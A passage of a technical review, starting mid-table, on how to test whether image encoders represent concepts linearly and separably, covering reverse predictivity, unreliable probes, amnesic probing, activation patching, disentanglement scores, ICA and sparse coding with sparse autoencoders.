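| CLIP-B/16 (captions) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 (class labels) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

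None of these encoders was trained by parametric instance discrimination, so the table does not show where DIET or PIC would fall. The self-supervised encoders do not clearly differ from those trained on labels or captions. Within the DINOv3 family, position can be decoded slightly better from the larger models but accounts for less of their variance, as one would expect if larger models also represent more of everything else.

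The apparent benefit of pretraining depends on the baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues decoded positions slightly better from an untrained ResNet-50 than from the trained one, but they left the untrained network out of their main count because its normalisation layers had never been adjusted to any data. Raw pixels did better still, with an R² of 0.995 after each image was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The reverse R² was 0.17 and the share of the ceiling 0.42, close to or above most of the trained encoders' scores. Pretraining improves greatly on an untrained transformer here, but on these measures it does not improve on raw pixels.

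Kutluozen and colleagues describe DINOv3 as lying between a random network and a linear world model. This holds when DINOv3 is compared with its own untrained version, but not when it is compared with the untrained network in the simulation, whose reverse R² of about 0.2 was no lower than DINOv3's. Scores from the two settings are hard to compare, partly because the scenes also vary in skin hue and in the direction people face. Even an ideal encoder of the whole scene would use some of its variance for these properties, so it would score below 1 on position alone.

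Spectral concentration gives clearer evidence of what training adds. With no more than the 12 largest directions whitened, DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.26 and the untrained network scored 0.03. In AquaWorld, the trained encoder's 17 largest directions covered 90 percent of the variance that position can predict, while untrained versions needed 55 to 59.

For their main transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues used the average of the patch vectors instead of the class token. Predictions from DINOv3-B/16 had a correlation of 0.91 with the true positions within one style and 0.65 across styles. The untrained network's correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. They call training's contribution style-invariant because the gap between the two networks stayed at about 0.4. That seems too strong, because the squared correlations show that the trained encoder's probe accounted for 83 percent of the variance within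 a style and 42 percent across styles. Correlation also ignores errors of scale. With the class token, the transferred predictions were useless until the researchers rescaled them using images in the new style, and even then the R² was only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

The scenes are also easier to decode because each person and animal moves within its own lane, so a probe can distinguish them by location. In an earlier test with two cartoon faces that could appear anywhere, the R² for each factor stayed below about 0.45, even for the trained encoder.

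### Photographs of faces and simple rendered objects

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Kutluozen and colleagues used 20,000 of the photographs and three of the rendered datasets for studying disentanglement. The results below are for DINOv3-B/16's class token, again with the trained score first.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
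|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| Shapes 3D | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D (rendered) | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

The CelebA results resemble those for the cartoon scenes. Training raised every score, but the attributes still accounted for well under half of what they could. CLIP reached the same share of its ceiling as DINOv3. The forward gap between the trained and untrained networks is probably too large, because these probes used a fixed penalty, which had unfairly lowered the untrained network's scores on the cartoons.

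On dSprites and Shapes 3D, the untrained network has by far the higher reverse score. Its representation of such simple pictures varies mostly along a few directions, and a few factors, such as an object's position and colour, explain much of the variation in the raw pixels (84 percent of the variance on Shapes 3D). A network that stays close to its input can therefore get a high reverse score without having learned anything. On MPI3D, which network scores higher depends on whether one divides the score by the ceiling.

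The result also depends on how researchers code the factors. In the table, factors that wrap around, such as hue, appear as a sine and a cosine. When Kutluozen and colleagues instead coded every factor as a plain number, the trained encoder did slightly better on Shapes 3D. The difference changed sign with the coding in two of six combinations of encoder and dataset. They conclude that reverse predictivity should not serve as a general score of an encoder's quality.

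### What a low reverse score can mean

A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but the representation could still encode them in some other orderly way, because all the measures are linear and reverse predictivity gives most weight to high-variance directions.

For example, let z be a position spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the encoder return f = (z, 2z²). The representation depends only on position, and a probe decodes position perfectly from the first coordinate. But z² is uncorrelated with z, so a linear function of z predicts none of the variance in the second coordinate. The two coordinates have variances of 0.33 and 0.36, so the reverse R² is 0.48. More than half of the variance counts as unrelated to position only because the second coordinate is a nonlinear function of it.

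Some trained networks arrange concepts along curves or in clusters. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. It also includes a 2025 result by Walker and colleagues that DINOv2 represents handwritten digits by their closeness to central points rather than along directions.

Reverse predictivity undervalues a factor that has its own direction but accounts for little variance, or that matters in only a few images. A single concept, such as "texture" in ImageNet-X, could explain at most the share of variance along the direction in which the representation varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues note that transfer tests can detect such factors better. Superposition, in which a representation encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, can make a probe fail even when the representation is linear in its factors.

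### Predicting clusters from concepts

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) also predicted representations from concepts, in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*. They first grouped ImageNet photographs with similar representations into 1,000 clusters. They then labelled each photograph with its ImageNet class and the predictions of other classifiers for objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Finally, they fitted a linear classifier to predict a photograph's cluster from all these labels together.

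Their score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts,

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts),

where H is entropy. With four equally common clusters, it takes 2 bits to specify one. If the labels narrow the choice to two equally likely clusters, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the score is 1 bit. Laina and colleagues rescaled the score to allow for the number of clusters.

Sorting images into clusters avoids some of the problems with curvature. Suppose an encoder places red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four separate tight clusters, arranged so that no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour does no better than chance, but the reverse classifier can still predict an image's cluster from its colour and shape together. This shows that the encoder has grouped the images into categories that people can name.

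On real encoders, the reverse score tended to rise with linear evaluation accuracy, but the two measures ranked some encoders differently. With a ResNet-50, DINO was 4.2 points more accurate than MoCo-v2 on ImageNet classes, but its reverse score was slightly lower, at 68.7 out of 100 compared with 69.0. A supervised ResNet-50 had a reverse score of 83.2.

They also measured how much each group of concepts adds to the score when the classifier already has the ImageNet class as an input. For the early contrastive method MoCo-v1, scene labels added 2.9 points and texture labels 1.0. For the later MoCo-v3, scene labels added only 0.3, and texture labels slightly lowered the score. They conclude that better methods form clusters closer to ImageNet's classes and rely less on texture. But MoCo-v3 may still encode scene and texture, because clustering depends on distances, and a concept encoded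 along a direction with little variance barely affects them. Dividing ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters is also likely to separate them about as coarsely as the 1,000 classes do.

Some clusters still differed in ways the class labels did not cover. For example, two clusters of French horn images became much easier to tell apart when the labels included whether a person was in the picture.

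### When the probe reads a correlated concept

All of the measures so far are based on the assumption that the probe has found the intended concept. Suppose half of the photographs in a collection show a boat, and water appears in 90 percent of the boat photographs and 10 percent of the others. An encoder's representation has one coordinate that is 1 when there is water and −1 when there is not, and it contains no other information about boats. A probe for "boat" puts its weight on this coordinate and is 90 percent accurate on new photographs from the same collection. It is wrong on every photograph of a boat in dry dock or a lake without boats.

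A probe for boats may also rely on water, even when the encoder gives boats a separate coordinate. Suppose the representation is (boat, water), with each coordinate equal to 1 or −1, and the training set contains only boats on water, at (1, 1), and dry scenes without boats, at (−1, −1). Both groups lie at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary if the probe uses only the boat coordinate, and 1.41 if it weights the two coordinates equally. A penalty on large weights favours the greater distance, so the probe will use both coordinates. For a boat in dry dock, at (1, −1), the two contributions cancel and the image falls on the decision boundary.

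This representation is disentangled with respect to boats and water, so the error comes entirely from the probe and its training images. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a more general version of this result for probes that maximise the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Such a probe will use a second feature even if the first is enough for perfect accuracy, as long as the second also separates the training examples nearest the boundary. The two features can disagree on the other training examples.

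Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. Although no image in its training data contained the object, the second probe still identified it with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes.

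The two probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlated features. The experiment probably overstates this share. The second probe is trained on the first one's errors, so it will partly match the first probe whatever that probe detects. If the first misclassifies cows as horses because of their legs and fur, the second will also come to detect legs and fur, which are real parts of a horse. These probes were also unusually prone to fitting accidental patterns in the data, because they had only 100 training images, far more coordinates than images, and no penalty on the weights. The result still shows that accuracy alone cannot confirm which concept a probe has found.

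### When the network does not use what the probe finds

Even a probe that decodes exactly the right concept shows only that the representation contains the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the network's output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words.

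Their method fits a linear probe with weight vector w for a property such as part of speech, then removes that direction from each representation h:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

A new probe may still be able to predict the property from the directions that remain, so "Amnesic Probing" repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the directions it uses, until no linear probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. It then measures how well BERT identifies words from what is left. Because removing any directions can do damage, it also removes an equal number of random ones for comparison. All figures in the table are percentages.

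| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. BERT may use it only in earlier layers. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little in that setting, but far less than parts of speech,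 whose removal lowered accuracy by 24 points.

Correlated concepts complicate removal too. In the example with boats and water, the probe's direction is (1, 1). Removing it turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which erases the water along with the boat. If a network had been using only water, its performance would collapse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using boats. Kumar and colleagues showed that removal methods can fail in this way and can eventually destroy all the useful information in the representation. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, so after each removal they gave the network the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its final part. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing those relations had evidently removed other information too.

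This objection applies mainly to removals that do harm. If removing too much still does no harm, as with phrase boundaries in the first test, it is hard to argue that the network needed the property at that layer.

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information from the representation tests whether the network needs it, while patching tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

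In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a Vision Transformer to count up to ten black shapes, then tested it with patching. In the final layers, a linear probe could decode the total from a single patch containing one shape, with more than 90 percent accuracy. But replacing that patch's vector with one from an image with a different total did not change the network's answer. This is partly because the network's classifier uses only the class token, so the patches cannot affect the answer once they have passed on their information.

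In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the total from these patches much less accurately, but copying a shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. A poor probe score therefore does not prove that information is unimportant. Huang and Chang found the same patterns in all 20 pairs of images they tested, though they used one small network and very simple pictures.

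The direction a probe uses to read a concept can also differ from the direction that changes it. Suppose f₁ = z₁ + z₂ and f₂ = z₂. The probe for z₁ computes f₁ − f₂, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing z₁ by one moves the representation by (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the representation would raise z₁ by two and lower z₂ by one. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore estimates two directions for each concept in a vision network, one to detect it and one to test how it affects the prediction.

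Ordinary image classifiers also contain information that they mostly don't use. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. When a ResNet-50's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape only 28 percent of the time. Yet a linear probe on the network's last convolutional layer identified the shape among 16 options with 66 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

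Hermann and colleagues also compared training methods by fitting new ImageNet classifiers to frozen encoders. With a ResNet-50, the classifier chose shape 37 percent of the time after SimCLR training. It chose shape only 14 percent of the time after training with a descendant of Exemplar-CNN, the lowest of any method they tried with that network. That descendant replaced the surrogate classes with a loss that pulls copies of the same image together, so the result may not carry over to DIET. They did not probe these self-supervised encoders for shape, so the results don't show whether the encoders lacked shape information or the classifiers didn't use it.

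*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what affects a network's output. To test the hypothesis that DIET relies on texture, researchers would have to keep the classification head after training, remove the texture directions from f(x) and count how many training images the head still classifies correctly.

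## From linearly mixed to separated concepts

Even when a probe finds the right concept and the network uses it, the representation may still mix that concept with others. Take the earlier example of an encoder that mixes an object's position z₁ and size z₂. Suppose the two factors are independent and have variance 1, and the encoder returns

f₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and f₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Linear probes recover both factors exactly, and reverse predictivity is also 1, so the encoder counts as a perfect linear world model by the main test of Kutluozen and colleagues. But each coordinate correlates equally strongly with both factors. f₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with position and with size, and f₂ has correlations of the same magnitude, one of them negative.

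### Scores that detect mixing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well coordinates and factors match one to one. It pairs each factor with a different coordinate and is the average absolute correlation across the pairs, using the pairing that makes this average highest. In the example, both possible pairings give 0.71. With four factors mixed equally into four coordinates, the score would be 0.5.

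Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a set of three scores in 2018: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). As Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, explain, the calculation starts with a probe that predicts the factors from the representation. Let R_ij be the importance of coordinate i for predicting factor j. For a linear probe on standardised coordinates, this is the size of the weight as a share of all the weights for that factor. The disentanglement of coordinate i is

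D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij, with P_ij = R_ij / Σ_k R_ik,

where K is the number of factors. D_i is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average of the D_i, weighted by each coordinate's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across the coordinates, so it is 1 if one coordinate is enough to predict each factor. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

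In the example, every importance is one half, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0 while informativeness is 1. The table compares this encoder with three others. The last row assumes that the factors follow a bell curve.

| Encoder output | Linear probe R² | Reverse predictivity | MCC | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ and z₂ rotated by 10 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
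| the equal mixture above | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| z₁³ and z₂³ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1 |

A linear probe measures only the part of informativeness that a linear function can extract. It cannot detect mixing, and it gives a lower score to the cubed factors even though each has its own coordinate. The table also shows that MCC and D have very different scales, since a rotation of 10 degrees barely changes MCC but reduces D by more than half.

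Eastwood and colleagues added a score called explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still extract the information. They fit probes of increasing capacity, plot the test loss of each, and calculate

E = 1 − A/A₀,

where A is the area between this curve and its lowest point, and A₀ is the area there would be if the loss fell in a straight line from a guessing baseline to the best possible value. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. If the simplest probe is linear and both informativeness and explicitness are 1, the representation recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map. Separating them, up to order and sign, requires disentanglement and completeness of 1 as well.

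Wider representations tend to be more explicit. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it, on photographs of a robotic arm that varied in seven factors. A vector of 10 numbers had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. With 500 numbers, the scores were 1.0 and 0.93. A linear probe may therefore succeed on a wide encoder partly because of the encoder's width.

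All of these scores can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested them on artificial representations whose degree of mixing was known. MCC can approach 1 for a mixed representation if the factors are correlated. For example, an encoder that returns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ has an MCC of 0.89 when the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9.

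MCC also rises when there are many coordinates and few images, because it uses the best match among many candidates. For m random coordinates and n images, the best correlation with a factor is about √(2 ln m / n). A ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates, and the balanced test set for "larger" in ImageNet-X has 230 images, so the best correlation would be about 0.26 even if none of the coordinates were related to that factor.

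The disentanglement score has the opposite weakness, because it ignores missing factors. Joshi and colleagues found that an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors could still get a perfect score. R² performed best in their tests, but it does not measure how well the factors are separated.

### What the instance discrimination theorem recovers

The equal mixture of position and size is consistent with the DIET theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only up to a linear map. The mixture is a reflection, so it is consistent even with the version for unit-length weight vectors, which allows only rotations and reflections. A fitted map close to a rotation, as in their synthetic tests, therefore rules out stretching, but the concepts may still be mixed.

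They nevertheless describe these tests as showing "successful disentanglement of latent factors", using "disentanglement" in its older, looser sense. Joshi and colleagues reserve the word for representations that match the factors up to order and scale, which is close to how this report uses it. Patrik Reizinger is an author of both papers, so they differ over terminology rather than mathematics. But a reader who takes "disentanglement" in the stricter sense would think the theorem proves more than it does.

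Nelson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the ImageNet-X experiment, which they say shows linear decoding but lacks "a clear disentanglement result".

### Why images alone are not enough

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not only the bell curves in the earlier example. The proof constructs a second set of factors that could equally well have generated the images:

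1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that every new entry depends on every old one. The entries remain independent and keep the same bell curve.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to give each entry the distribution of an original factor.

For example, an object at the 84th percentile for position and the 50th for size has bell-curve values of 1 and 0. After the equal mixture, both values are 0.71, so the object is at the 76th percentile on both new factors. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, and an adjusted generator can produce exactly the same images from them. But a change in one old factor changes all the new ones. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that an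 encoder that is disentangled for one set must be entangled for the other. Each rotation gives another set of factors, so there are infinitely many.

More images do not help, because both sets of factors produce the same distribution of images. However, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, which might lead a particular model to learn the original factors rather than the scrambled ones. The theorem also covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects a similar result to hold for dependent ones.

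Instance discrimination avoids part of the problem because augmentation provides information about which views belong together. Under the DIET theorem's assumptions, this rules out every nonlinear scrambling and leaves only an unknown linear map. The four steps above no longer apply, because they produce a nonlinear scrambling unless the factors follow bell curves. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that a linear mixture of independent factors can be undone, up to order and scale, if at most one factor follows a bell curve.

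### Unmixing with independent component analysis

The method for doing this is the linear form of ICA, which works on the encoder's outputs after training:

1. Subtract the average representation from every image's representation.
2. Find the directions in which the representations vary and rescale each to variance 1. Researchers call this whitening. It removes any stretching, so only a rotation or reflection remains unknown.
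3. Rotate the whitened coordinates until their distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible.

Step 3 works because sums of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves. A common measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for a factor spread evenly over an interval. If position and size are both spread evenly, a coordinate that mixes them at an angle a has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴a + sin⁴a). In the equal mixture, a is 45 degrees and the value is −0.6. Rotating the coordinates brings the value to −1.2 only when each coordinate contains a single factor. If both factors follow a bell curve, the value is 0 at every angle, so ICA cannot find the rotation that separates them.

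The result still has no labels. ICA does not reveal which coordinate is position, or whether higher values mean left or right.

Nelson and colleagues used a theorem about autoencoders to show that whitening and ICA recover the factors approximately, up to order and sign, under certain assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct images perfectly, and neither the image generator nor the decoder can distort distances much. Moving a white square of fixed size across a black background satisfies the last condition, since each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

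They tested this in March 2026 on four sets of images with known factors: Shapes 3D, photographs of the MPI3D robotic arm, rendered living rooms, and rendered kitchens. The table gives averages over the four sets. Modularity measures whether each coordinate encodes only one factor. Explicitness measures whether the coordinates together capture all the factors, and compactness measures whether only one coordinate encodes each factor.

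| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The last three methods add penalties during training to encourage separation. A plain autoencoder with ICA scored higher than all three on modularity, though two of them produced more compact representations. ICA's effect varied by dataset, raising modularity from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes 3D but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on MPI3D.

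The rise in explicitness is harder to explain, because ICA applies only a linear map and should not change what an unpenalised linear probe can decode. It may come from the choice of a different autoencoder, since Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to select the strength of weight decay. The scores therefore also show the best case, because the true factors are not available for photographs.

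For large pretrained models, Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA makes the representations of separately trained networks more similar. They measured the average distance between two networks' representations after matching their coordinates one to one, after running ICA on both, and after applying the best possible rotation between them. ICA closed 59 percent of the gap between the one-to-one match and the best rotation for a pair of masked autoencoders, 40 percent for two supervised ResNet-18 networks and 25 percent for two language models. ICA was not given the best rotation, so the coordinates it finds are partly a property of the data and the task. But two networks' coordinates could match each other without matching any true factor, so this is weaker evidence of separation than the autoencoder tests.

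Under the DIET theorem's assumptions, ICA probably could not separate the linearly mixed latent factors. The theorem places the factors on a sphere, where their squares add up to 1, so they cannot be independent, as ICA assumes. If the classes cover the sphere evenly, the distribution of the factors also stays the same after any rotation, so ICA cannot identify the correct one. Real photographs may lack this symmetry, in which case ICA might work well on a DIET encoder, but the two theorems together would not guarantee it.

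### Superposition

Sparse coding relies on a different property of the factors, that only a few are active in any one image. A photograph may show a leopard and snow, but not most of the other things that photographs can show. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose sparse coding as the step after linear recovery. They use the DIET theorem's result for supervised classifiers to explain why representations should be linear mixtures.

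They also give some direct evidence that images combine in this way. They added a Vision Transformer's representation of a photograph of a dog to its representation of a photograph of a cat, and compared the sum with its representation of a photograph of both animals. In ten such comparisons, the two were more similar than a baseline predicts, but this was not true when they used pixels instead of representations. Simple addition can't record which color belongs to which shape, however, because the sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle is blue or red.

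Unlike ICA in its basic form, sparse coding can handle superposition, in which a representation linearly encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. Suppose three concepts, a leopard, trees and snow, have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and at most two are active in any photograph. An encoder returns only two numbers:

f₁ = 2z₁ − z₂ − z₃ and f₂ = z₂ − z₃.

Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves both numbers unchanged, so infinitely many combinations give the same representation. For example, a leopard at 0.9 with snow at 0.6 gives (1.2, −0.6), and so do strengths of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7, which are each 0.1 higher. Only one of these combinations has no negative strengths and at least one strength of zero, so knowing that at most two concepts are active is enough to recover the strengths.

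A linear probe cannot use this knowledge. Suppose a researcher wants to detect leopards whose strength is above one half, and the training photographs show either leopards among trees or trees in snow. The rule f₁ + f₂ > 1 works perfectly on these photographs, because f₁ + f₂ equals 2z₁ − 2z₃ and snow never appears with a leopard. For the leopard in snow, the total is 0.6, so the probe outputs "no". If the strengths are evenly distributed, the probe's accuracy on photographs of leopards in snow is 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a rule that always outputs "no".

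Adding leopards in snow to the training set would not fully solve the problem, because the correct rule for all three pairs, f₁ + |f₂| > 1, is not linear. The representation is a linear function of the concepts and contains all the information about them, but a linear probe still cannot decode the leopard reliably. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are concepts and the mixture is invertible, some weighted sum of the coordinates equals z₁ for every combination, so a linear probe can decode the leopard reliably.

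Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the linear recovery theorem assumes equal numbers of factors and dimensions, so it does not prove that an encoder in superposition would be linear. They also point out that the theorem's latents are dense, whereas sparse coding needs factors that are mostly zero.

### How sparse coding works

Sparse coding has to find both the strengths of the concepts in each image and the direction that each concept adds to the representation. The directions form the columns of a matrix W, called a dictionary. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

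1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the strengths h for each representation y that minimise ‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|h_j|. The second term favours solutions in which most strengths are zero.
2. Keep the strengths fixed and change the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error ‖y − Wh‖², holding every column at length 1.

The length limit in step 2 prevents the algorithm from evading the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns huge.

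A standard method for step 1 is FISTA, which starts with every strength at zero. It calculates the error in the reconstruction and adjusts all the strengths to reduce it. Then it moves each strength towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets any that would cross zero to exactly zero. It repeats this a few hundred times, using momentum from the previous change to converge faster. A strength that is set to zero early can become nonzero again once the other strengths have changed.

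Sparse methods can recover concept strengths when the number of dimensions is larger than roughly k log(N/k), where N is the number of concepts and k is how many are active at once. For a million concepts with 100 active, this is about 920. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. The paper also cites a recent result that linear decoding would need about 20,000. Nobody knows the true values of N and k for photographs, but if they are close to those in this example, a ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions might be enough for sparse coding and far too few for linear probes to decode every concept.

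These figures are also for a known dictionary. In practice, the algorithm has to learn the dictionary from the representations, which is the harder part.

### Tests on new combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well several methods handle unfamiliar combinations of concepts. They made artificial representations by drawing sparse concept strengths at random and multiplying them by a random matrix with fewer rows than columns. The task was to predict whether the strength of concept 1 exceeded one half. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data.

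They compared linear probes with sparse coding and with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in large models. A sparse autoencoder also learns a dictionary, but it replaces the repeated calculation in step 1 with a small network that estimates all the strengths in one pass. This is much faster, but the network learns which concepts usually occur together and may do badly when they occur in other combinations.

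With the true dictionary, FISTA was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the information needed for the task was always present. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding was about 92 percent accurate on new combinations for up to 500 concepts, compared with about 83 percent for linear probes. With more concepts, sparse coding learned a worse dictionary and fell behind the probes. At 10,000 concepts, its MCC was only about 0.3.

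Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size. In most cases their MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with far more training data. To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' dictionaries and replaced their one-pass networks with FISTA, but this barely helped. Most of the dictionary columns pointed in the wrong directions. One type of autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths, learned a good dictionary for 100 concepts but not for 5,000.

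The linear probes failed less badly than the leopard example might suggest. At 10,000 concepts, a set of probes trained to predict every concept had an MCC of 0.07, but on new combinations the probe for concept 1 still scored a positive example above a negative one about 93 percent of the time. A probe can therefore still be useful for one task when the representation has become almost impossible to unmix linearly.

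Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on text classification, using the internal activity of two language models. The corrected results for the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, are averages over eight datasets:

| Method | Test accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 95.79% | 0.06 |
| linear probe on the raw activity | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| sparse autoencoder | 94.63% | 0.05 |

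The correction added a standard error for the linear probe and replaced standard deviations with standard errors for the other methods, without changing the conclusions. Sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the probe on six, but its average lead over the probe is only 0.17 points, which matters little in practice. The test data also contained no deliberately new combinations, so the test does not show whether the failure seen in the simulations occurs in real networks. No comparable test exists for image encoders trained by instance discrimination.

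### Whether people recognise the concepts

Klindt and colleagues suggest judging a learned dictionary by its interpretability when the true factors aren't available for comparison. They assume that people can understand a true factor more easily than a mixture. For example, a feature that responds only to elephants should be easier to understand than one that responds to both elephants and balls.

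In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, applied this idea to three image encoders: the self-supervised DINOv2, a Vision Transformer and SigLIP. They trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on each encoder's patch vectors, using three collections of photographs, and scored the features like this:

1. Find the ten images that activate a feature most, and divide each into a grid of 16 squares.
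2. Have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in every square.
3. Give a language model the captions and the feature's activations for five of the images, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the language model that explanation along with captions from the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

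A high score means a short description is enough to predict when the feature responds. The next table shows the average score for each kind of autoencoder over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset.

| Sparse autoencoder | Features active at once | Variance reconstructed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

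All the autoencoders reconstructed the representations well, but none of the 27 combinations had an average score above 0.44. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features are concepts people would recognise. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most measures of dictionary quality, including their own, correlated only weakly or moderately with one another.

These results are not quite a fair test of sparse coding. The theory behind it requires few concepts to be active at once, but half of the features in the standard autoencoders were active. The matching pursuit version, by far the sparsest, had the highest score in six of the nine combinations. Sparsity can't be the only thing that matters, though, since TopK was sparser than the standard version and did worse every time.

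The scores may also be too low because the language model is given captions instead of the images. A caption of one square may leave out the detail that activates a feature, and a concept such as pose may not be visible in any single square. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do contain relevant information.

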